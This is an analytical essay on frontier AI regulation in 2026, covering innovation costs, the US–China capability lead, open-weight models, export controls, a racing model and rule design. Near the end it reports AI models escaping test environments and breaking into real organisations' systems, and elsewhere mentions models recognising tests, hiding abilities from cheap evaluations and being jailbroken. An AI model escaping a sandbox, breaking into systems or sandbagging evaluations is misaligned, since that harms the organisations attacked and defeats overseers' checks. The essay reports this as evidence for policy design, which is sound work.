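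Rules may also help by making customers trust AI more, but the evidence for this is thin. The Oxford researchers note that app downloads rose by about 16% between late 2017 and late 2018, a period in which the GDPR took effect, but many other things affect downloads too. Trust can also move customers from one company to another without enlarging the market. Some open-weight developers fear they will lose customers this way if closed models come to look government-approved.

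### Progress in 2026 under California's law

Frontier AI has kept advancing quickly since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes striking advances in areas from mathematics to coding in the year after the law passed. Such a law is clearly compatible with rapid progress.

But the pace of progress doesn't show how much the law slowed it, because nobody can observe 2026 without the law. Suppose some measure of AI ability would have doubled every 4 months without SB 53 but doubled every 4.1 months with it. After a year, the measure would have risen about 7.6-fold instead of 8-fold. Observers would see only the 7.6-fold rise and call it rapid progress, even though the level reached was about 5% lower than it would have been without the law.

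Economists would normally compare companies covered by the law with similar companies outside it, as the Oxford researchers did with Apple's store. That is difficult here because nearly every leading American developer does business in California. Chinese labs are a poor comparison because they face different rules and have less access to advanced chips. Many models released in early 2026 were also well under way before the law took effect.

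The law also tested only a light form of regulation. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". Some people who usually distrust regulation accept this kind of rule. *Regulating the Frontier*, from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules. R Street disagrees and lists New York's RAISE Act among the ten worst state AI policies, but that law does not take effect until January 2027.

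A year of fast progress under SB 53 is therefore very weak evidence of how licensing or a long pre-release review would affect innovation. The clearest interruptions to frontier AI in 2026 had causes other than SB 53. The Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline in June, and OpenAI twice paused some of its own work.

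## Whether safety rules weaken a country against its rivals

A rule that delays a model by a month may harm a country more than the loss of a month's sales would if a rival uses the time to catch up. In September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown for this reason. He told reporters that the United States leads China in AI and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)). House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing the edge to China would be a national security threat.

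In June 2025, when David Sacks was still Trump's AI adviser, he called the AI race with China very close and thought China might be only three to six months behind. But the objections Garekar quotes him making to Amodei's appeal for a slowdown were about regulatory capture and liability rather than competition with China.

The China argument has four steps:

1. China will not follow an American safety rule.
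2. The rule slows American developers.
3. The American lead shrinks.
4. The United States has weaker tools to defend itself, or faces an opponent with better ones.

China is unlikely to follow an American rule, and its AI rules mostly govern what people read. Chinese developers also seem to build weaker safeguards. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), government testers gave a leading Chinese model ten tasks that involved writing code to exploit software flaws, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did.

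But China's refusal matters only if the rule slows American developers. Publishing a safety framework, as SB 53 requires, would barely slow a large lab. A review that delays each new model might slow it more, and the harm would depend on the size of the American lead.

### How far ahead the United States is

Researchers usually measure the lead by finding the date when the best American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is now. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as a question. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

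p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73% chance. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so a model gets more credit for doing well on hard tasks.

The estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of tasks. V4 Pro is about two months behind according to DeepSeek's own test results, but about eight months behind according to CAISI's. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of school mathematics problems, but on a test of abstract reasoning V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI's estimate is more believable than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on.

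CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but others have reached similar estimates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models' hacking abilities. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a similar index to hacking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the independent commentator scaling01, uses Epoch AI's method to estimate the position of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July.

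| Source | Chinese model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023 | Overall | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Overall | 4.4 to 5.3 |
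| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Some news reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% by October. These percentages are a poor guide to how many months separate the two countries, because when every leading model scores close to 100% on a test, a small difference in scores can reflect months of progress.

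Estimates of China's lag also depend on whether they look back or forward. Kimi K3 roughly matched American models from five months earlier, but scaling01 estimated that Chinese labs would need almost nine months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. They may have matched it sooner in hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party say that in September, five months after that announcement, an American developer reported that a new Chinese open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The committees conclude that the United States can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity, although five months is close to six, and Barry's later estimate is slightly longer.

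All these estimates compare models that the public can use or that companies have announced. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, so the lead inside the labs may be longer than the public lead. A reasonable working figure for the lead in late 2026 is four to eight months.

### A 30-day review against a seven-month lead

The June order's review lasts up to 30 days, about a seventh of a seven-month lead. The country could lose that month once, repeatedly or not at all, depending on what the review delays.

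Suppose a lab finishes a new model every six months, and Chinese labs keep their present pace. If the lab can work on its next model during the review, the public lead falls from seven months to six and stays there.

If the lab has to stop work during each review, it loses a month every time. The lead would then disappear after seven reviews, in about four years. A four-month lead, the low end of the estimates for hacking, would last a little over two years.

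The August framework's limits on employees' access to a new model fall somewhere in between. If the model makes researchers 1.5 times as productive, a month without it sets them back about ten days.

| What happens during the review | Development time lost per model | Seven-month development lead after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Only public release waits | None | 7 months |
| Researchers go back to an older model | 10 days | About 5 months |
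| Development stops | 30 days | About 2 months |

So a government that worries about China should let developers keep working during a review, under strict security, instead of only arguing about whether the review should take 14 days or 30. A slow office is also risky, because if each review took 90 days and stopped development, reviewing three models would use up a seven-month lead.

A review also delays some defenders less than it delays the public, because the June order gives government agencies and trusted partners a model first. A hospital that isn't a trusted partner has to wait, but so do hackers. The June suspension was worse for defence because it took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were already using it to repair software. This was the main complaint in the open letter.

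The fourth step of the argument therefore doesn't necessarily follow from the third. A country can delay public release and still give the best tools to its defenders, provided it chooses enough defenders. A rule that delays both defenders' access and development is much harder to justify.

### Foreign models that anyone can download

Pre-release reviews do little about models that foreign companies publish. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average, and many of these open-weight models are Chinese. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards.

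These models are already useful to hackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The House committees also cite reports that someone who broke into several large South Korean banks this autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. No American safety rule would have stopped that attacker from getting the model.

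When Kimi K3 came out, the American and British testers found that it was well behind the best American models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker can try repeatedly.

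American officials have few good ways to control such models. The White House's August framework does not restrict open models after release, and Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese ones (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*). The administration has considered putting Chinese developers on a trade blacklist and making American companies that host their models accept liability for security breaches. Either measure might reduce use by American businesses, but neither would stop a criminal abroad. The House committees say American businesses choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best.

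Export controls on American open-weight models face legal obstacles because such controls have traditionally exempted published information. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that a January 2025 rule on exporting model weights excluded published weights. That May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the whole rule. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little legal room to regulate open-weight models. In 2024, for example, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, which makes it harder to stretch an old export law to cover a new technology.

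Publishing weights might also count as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption source code, although the court later withdrew the ruling. It is uncertain whether the same reasoning would apply to weights, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide.

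Export controls can still work at the right "chokepoints", according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Computing power is an obvious one. Chris McGuire says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that Kimi K3 is too large for a laptop and that nearly all the chips that can run it come from American companies. A rule for cloud companies could therefore reach customers who rent chips to run it. The rule would work less well for smaller models, or for anyone who already owns the chips.

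Banning open-weight models at home could make the problem worse. Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere towards Chinese models without slowing China. Defenders also use open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also opposes a ban, but argues that open-weight developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks. That requirement would give foreign developers an advantage, so it makes most sense for dangers so serious that even one more source of a dangerous model would matter.

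### How much China copies

The China argument depends on Chinese labs keeping their pace if American labs slowed down. They might not, because some of their progress comes from American models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which avoids much of the cost of working out how to produce good answers.

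McGuire says all three leading American labs and the White House have accused Chinese companies of doing this on a massive scale. The House committees say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a user is, to collect the answers. Kimi K3 often calls itself Claude, the name of Anthropic's models, and writes like Claude. This suggests it was trained on Claude's answers, but a model might also learn the name from the many Claude conversations people post online.

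Nobody has measured how much of China's progress distillation explains. According to ChinaTechNews, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks China relies on distillation because it has only about a tenth of America's computing power. But *America First*, by mtslive, points out that Chinese labs have also developed techniques that American labs now use. On one index, scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones since autumn 2025. The cause could be distillation, but it could also be that following is easier than going first, or that Chinese labs concentrated on the abilities the index measures.

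The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weakness in hacking. If an American model refuses to write exploits, a rival cannot learn to write them from its answers. Safeguards may therefore protect part of the American lead as well as the public.

ChinaTechNews describes an analysis that compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier it pulls, who slows down when the boat does. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that policymakers should ask how big the gap would be if American labs slowed down, which depends on how much of China's ability is homegrown.

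Suppose half of China's progress comes from copying, and American labs stop all progress for six months. Copying would not stop at once, because Chinese labs are behind and could keep learning from American models that are already public. If that kept them at full speed for the whole six months, a seven-month lead would fall to one month. If copying did stop at once, Chinese labs would make only three months' progress, and the lead would fall to four months. The water-skier comparison is therefore too optimistic about a short pause, unless American labs also block the accounts that Chinese developers use.

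### Rules that protect the lead

Some safety rules, such as those that protect model weights from theft, help a country stay ahead. If a rival stole the weights of the best American model, it could gain overnight what would otherwise take months. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, a closed model of that size would fit on an ordinary large hard drive, and a thief could copy it over a one-gigabit connection in just over six hours (2.8 trillion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 1 billion bits a second).

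Protection against theft may be worth some delay. Suppose better security caused a single one-month delay, while a theft would erase the whole seven-month lead. Judged only by its effect on the lead, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a theft by more than about 14 percentage points. Companies have their own reasons to guard their models, but a lab racing another American lab may put off security work that the country would want done. The three state laws require developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights but don't set a minimum standard.

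Controls on chips could give developers more time for safety work. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would soon match American ones but argued that total computing power was a more lasting advantage. A country with more chips can run more experiments and serve more users even if its rival has an equally good model. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in a year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

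If the American advantage in computing is ten to one, a safety measure that raised every American lab's computing costs by 20%, like OpenAI's new monitoring, would cut that advantage to about eight to one. That loss is real, but smuggled chips or looser export controls could easily cause a larger one. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. If the race is too close to allow time for safety tests, it is hard to justify those sales.

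*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that the government should abandon export controls that miss their aims and have serious unintended consequences. A Lawfare commentary calls it a fallacy to think that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead. Yet *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, so any lead they protect may be temporary.

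### Encryption and satellites

The United States has lost business to foreign rivals through export controls before. In the 1990s it treated strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, much like a weapon. American companies could sell software with 128-bit keys at home but generally had to limit exported versions to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, found the right one in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

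Foreign companies sold the strong encryption that American companies could not export. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, including 167 that used strong methods. The US government dropped most of the export limits in January 2000. But in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites, including ones Americans relied on, into using the weak versions. The limits presumably also made foreign messages easier for American intelligence agencies to read, a benefit that sales figures don't include.

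The satellite controls followed a scandal over American companies that had helped China investigate failed rocket launches. From March 1999, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. According to industry figures, American companies' share of global satellite-manufacturing revenue fell from about 63% in the late 1990s to about 42% over the following decade. A European company designed satellites without the controlled American parts, and China launched some of them. Congress relaxed the rules in 2013, but not for China.

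The controls probably caused only part of that fall. Several satellite-phone companies went bankrupt around 2000, which hurt the American manufacturers that had supplied them.

Both cases are better evidence about export controls than about safety rules, since neither required companies to test their products or protect the public. They count against measures like the June suspension, which cut off foreign customers who could turn to a Chinese model, but are less relevant to SB 53, which lets developers sell to anyone. Chip controls are more like these cases, but only a few companies can make the best AI chips today, whereas dozens of countries could write encryption software in the 1990s.

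### How a race erodes caution

Fear of losing a race can make AI more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of caution, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus caution wins. If the winner's caution is *s*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

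The model also includes "enmity", *e*, which measures how much a team minds a rival winning. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows the teams' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can win only by being less careful than the leader by at least Δ. It would then win with a caution of about *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, it gets a result worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The leader can be only as careful as it can afford to be without making the gamble attractive, which gives

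*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a caution of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, caution rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. A bigger lead makes the race safer, as supporters of the China argument would expect, but so does believing that a rival's victory would be bearable. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" raises enmity.

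The race can also become more dangerous when teams know more about one another. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 0.6. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a caution of 0.3. If each team knows both capabilities, the leader's average caution falls to 0.2, because the leader takes little care when the race is close. Inspections and shared test results might therefore increase the danger unless the two sides also agree on limits.

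The model simplifies the race by assuming one finish line, one winner and a fixed trade-off between speed and safety. In reality, some precautions, such as protecting weights from theft, help the leader stay ahead. The model's numbers are only illustrations.

But it helps explain why a domestic rule could be useful even if China ignores it. The leading American labs are much closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals. If the best American lab leads the second by 0.05 and China by 0.35, and enmity is 1 throughout, competition at home limits the leader's caution to 0.05. A rule that required every American lab to take the same precautions would remove that pressure and let the leader raise its caution to 0.35 before a Chinese lab had reason to gamble. The chance of disaster would fall from 95% to 65%. If the rule required caution above 0.35, a Chinese lab could win by taking fewer precautions.

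## Design features that keep rules in proportion

Lawmakers rarely get a rule's strictness right the first time, whether they worry more about a catastrophe or about losing a lead to China. They can still choose features that aim the rule at the models that need it and make mistakes easier to correct, though each of these features can fail.

### Thresholds

A threshold determines which developers a rule covers. Most risks vary continuously, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out, but a threshold either includes a developer or excludes it. Lawmakers have to compromise between tracking the danger they care about and using a criterion they can measure.

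Training computation is a popular threshold for rules because officials can define and check it fairly easily. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it also tracks ability closely for a given type of model, and it spares small developers because the largest training runs are expensive.

But the link between training computation and ability has weakened. In 2024 many people expected OpenAI's next frontier model to need far more training than the last. Instead, the company released o1, which reasons before it answers and does better with more time to think (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 training operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a model that reasons longer or makes repeated attempts might need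 only 10^24 training operations to gain an ability that takes 10^26 in a model that answers in one pass.

The same threshold will also catch more and more ordinary models. Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26, in February 2025. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Lowering the threshold to catch dangerous small models would make this problem worse. *Small models, big threats* (2026) calculates that the computation used for one academic biomedical experiment could instead produce hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content, so a limit low enough to stop a disinformation campaign would also catch the experiment.

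Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models, for example companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. A company could not escape such a rule by training a slightly smaller model, and the rule could cover dangers that do not come from any one model, such as sabotage by an employee. But it would miss a small company that distils a dangerous model from a larger one. A revenue test would also miss a rich lab with nothing to sell, and so would the FRONTIER Act's tiers.

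Rules based on a model's tested capability track the danger most closely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that members of the industry body, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already use tested capability in their own policies. The main drawback is that someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies, and the test may be wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes.

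| Threshold | Harmless models it can catch | Dangerous models it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Ordinary models, once computing is cheap | Small models that reason for longer or learn from a larger one |
| Company size | A large company's minor products | A small company's dangerous model |
| Tested capability | Models that do well only on unrealistic tests | Models whose full ability the testers fail to draw out |

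*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that different thresholds serve different purposes and cannot replace one another. A law could use computation or research spending to decide who must run tests, and use the test results to decide who must add safeguards. If a harmless model exceeded the computing threshold, its developer would pay only for the tests.

Maldonado wants CAISI to keep redefining the frontier so that the category stays small. That would save paperwork, but a model that can break into a bank is still dangerous after ten better models come out. The definition should depend on how dangerous a model is, even if the list of covered models grows.

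### What a model adds to existing tools

A capable model adds little risk if people can do the same harm with tools they already have. Researchers call the risk a model adds beyond those tools "marginal risk". SB 53 applies this idea by excluding harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

The common scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others is a way to measure added risk. Anthropic published an early draft in July 2026. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four questions:

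- **Capability gain:** How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? The top score of 4 is for expert-level results or major help to experts.
- **Breadth:** How many kinds of target or attack does it work on? A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** How easily can an attacker learn the technique? A public one gets full marks.

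The sum determines the jailbreak's level, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors can raise the final level, for example if a fix will take a long time, but they cannot lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have rated as serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

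This moving baseline can let danger build up in small steps. If ten new models in a row each made an attack 10% more dangerous than the previous model did, no single step would look alarming, but the danger would rise about 2.6-fold (1.1^10). Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids this buildup but could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises against comparing a new model with every model available, because some already lack proper safeguards.

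Regulators could compare a model with both today's tools and a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with a search engine in 2022. The first comparison shows whether restricting the model would help, and the second shows how much the overall danger has grown.

The other weakness is that developers grade their own failures. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support a shared scale but note that a lab that boasts about its safeguards has a reason to play down a jailbreak. They propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert and publishing figures on how often a lab overrules that expert. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar rating system in November. A common scale would make labs' ratings easier to compare, but this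 one comes from a forum whose members are the labs.

### Test results, expiry dates and reviews

A rule can start light and become stricter only when a test gives a reason to tighten it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to European law, which requires official measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced. A test is suitable if it gives useful information about the risk, necessary if no lighter test would work as well, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

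Their example is a model that might find and exploit unknown software flaws. A developer could start with HonestCyberEval, a cheap test that shows the model the code containing a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack. If the model passes, the developer might test it on BountyBench, which is closer to a security expert's real work, and then on CyberGym, which has more tasks and costs the most.

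Suppose, for illustration, that the cheap test costs $10,000 and the full test costs $1 million. Giving 20 models the full test would cost $20 million. If all 20 took the cheap test and only four showed enough ability to need the full one, the total would be $4.2 million. But a model that hid its ability in the cheap test would avoid the full one, so regulators should also give the full test to a few randomly chosen models that the cheap test screened out.

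An expiry date makes officials justify a restriction again or let it end. This works well for an emergency order, because the facts may change within weeks. It works less well for a statute, because Congress fails to pass most bills and might let a useful law lapse. Officials can also renew an order out of habit unless the law requires new evidence each time.

Reviews need to be frequent and lead to changes. If models' hacking ability doubled every four months, it would grow eight times over between yearly reviews but only about 1.7 times between quarterly ones. SB 53 requires a yearly reassessment of its definitions, whereas the European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold itself, as Maldonado notes.

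Some proposals would let officials loosen the rules but not tighten them. The FRONTIER Act's July text would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, and Anthropic's leaked draft would leave any tightening to Congress. Hashim reports that Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, criticised that draft and said a law overriding many state safety rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". A power to tighten the rules could also be used badly, so the law should require officials to publish their evidence and accept comments before using it, except in an emergency.

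### Fair procedure and exemptions for defenders

Giving developers notice of rules and written reasons for decisions is useful even to a government that cares only about safety, because developers can't plan for a rule they don't know about or fix a problem that officials haven't explained. Officials can hold back the details of a dangerous technique from the public and still give them to the developer.

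Longer restrictions should require stronger evidence. Suppose a suspected flaw would cause $10 billion in harm if it were real, and each week without the model costs users $100 million. If finding and fixing the flaw would take one week, a pause is worthwhile if the chance that the flaw is real exceeds 1%. If it would take 26 weeks, the pause would cost $2.6 billion, and the chance would have to exceed 26%. Officials can therefore start a short pause on weak evidence, but they should need much stronger evidence to extend it.

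Appeals must also be quick. Lawfare describes a possible industry body for AI whose members could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. If both appeals together took four months and a developer replaced its models every six months, a successful appeal would save only the last two months of a model's commercial life.

Exemptions for defenders are difficult because defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same thing. In its rules for Fable 5, Anthropic classifies penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems, as "high-risk dual use". It expects to block such requests until it can better ensure that only people it trusts have access. It aims to allow routine work such as fixing known flaws, but its filters still block some of this by mistake.

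Limiting access to a list of trusted users solves part of the problem. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. But a list can leave out small hospitals and water companies, which also need protection, and every added user gives attackers another account to steal. Lawmakers could let security firms on the list work for smaller organisations, which would then benefit without needing their own access.

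### How incident reports and outside access produce evidence

One company's incident report can lead another company to find problems of its own. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

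The search had missed some records, which Anthropic found in August while preparing files for METR. They included a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Someone had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet while telling Claude it was in a simulation.

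That finding could support a narrow rule, such as a check that a hacking test has no internet connection before it starts. Without the disclosures, lawmakers might have required nothing, or restricted all hacking tests. But Anthropic searched its records voluntarily, and the state laws define incidents so narrowly that they might not have required a report.

Outside researchers find problems too, but they often have nowhere to report them. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, similar to the centre that ordinary software has had since 1988. It would grade reports, tell every affected lab and publish statistics.

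### The debate over "evidence-based" AI policy

In 2024 and 2025, people debated how much evidence AI rules should require. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, he said that AI rules must be based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wanted governments to have strong evidence before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. Their concern is reasonable, because an expensive rule against a danger that doesn't exist has no benefit.

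*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that waiting for evidence favours inaction. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. Good results can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. The paper also describes how tobacco companies delayed regulation by demanding more proof, and criticises five of the 17 researchers for not disclosing their ties to industry. Those ties are a reason to read the researchers' argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

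Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Weak evidence may justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a reporting duty sooner. Casper and colleagues list 15 process goals, including registration of models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully met only one as of February 2025, by creating an institute to study AI. State laws have since added several of the others.

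The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Mougan and colleagues note that a 2025 *Science* article by Bommasani's group also stressed the need to produce evidence faster. Lorica is cautious about new regulation but supports incident reporting and giving outside evaluators access to labs' internal models. He is more doubtful about a ban on AI that improves itself, because nobody has clearly defined what the ban would cover.

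The reply is a convincing argument for reports and outside access, which cost little if the danger turns out to be small. It is a much weaker argument for licensing. Process rules are also limited, because a reporting duty does not stop a disaster that comes without warning.

### A restriction based on weak evidence

The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how these features might correct a rule that is too strict. Officials had a warning about a jailbreak but little time to judge it. An order limited to seven days would have let them act at once and given CAISI time to test weaker models on the same tasks.

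According to Anthropic, those models could do the same things, so the jailbreak would probably have rated CJS-0. Because Anthropic wrote the scale and ran the tests, government testers would have needed to repeat the tests. If their results had matched Anthropic's, the order would have lapsed on 19 June, and Fable 5 could have returned 12 days earlier. An exemption for defenders could have kept Mythos 5 available to American organisations that officials had already checked.

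Written reasons would have helped Anthropic fix the right problem. If officials did have secret evidence that a Chinese group had used the jailbreak, they could have shown it to a judge in private and asked for more time.

### A sudden rise in hacking ability

Rules can also react too slowly. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks by itself. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for a competitor of Zhipu, but CAISI's assessment also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

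A yearly review could have missed both models. A duty triggered by a test result would have applied as soon as a lab found that its model could build such attacks. That duty could have required the lab to give defenders the model first, as Anthropic chose to do with Mythos Preview. Officials with the power to tighten rules could then have extended the duty to other American models that reached the same level, regardless of how much computation was used to train them.

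None of this would have bound Zhipu, so the main benefit would have been giving defenders time to repair software. A 30-day limit like the one in the June order would have ended defenders' head start about four months before GLM-5.3 arrived. A better rule would end the restriction when a freely available model can do the same thing, because after that the restriction mostly holds back defenders. The extra time helps only if defenders repair the flaws they find, even if they find 10,000, and users install the repairs.
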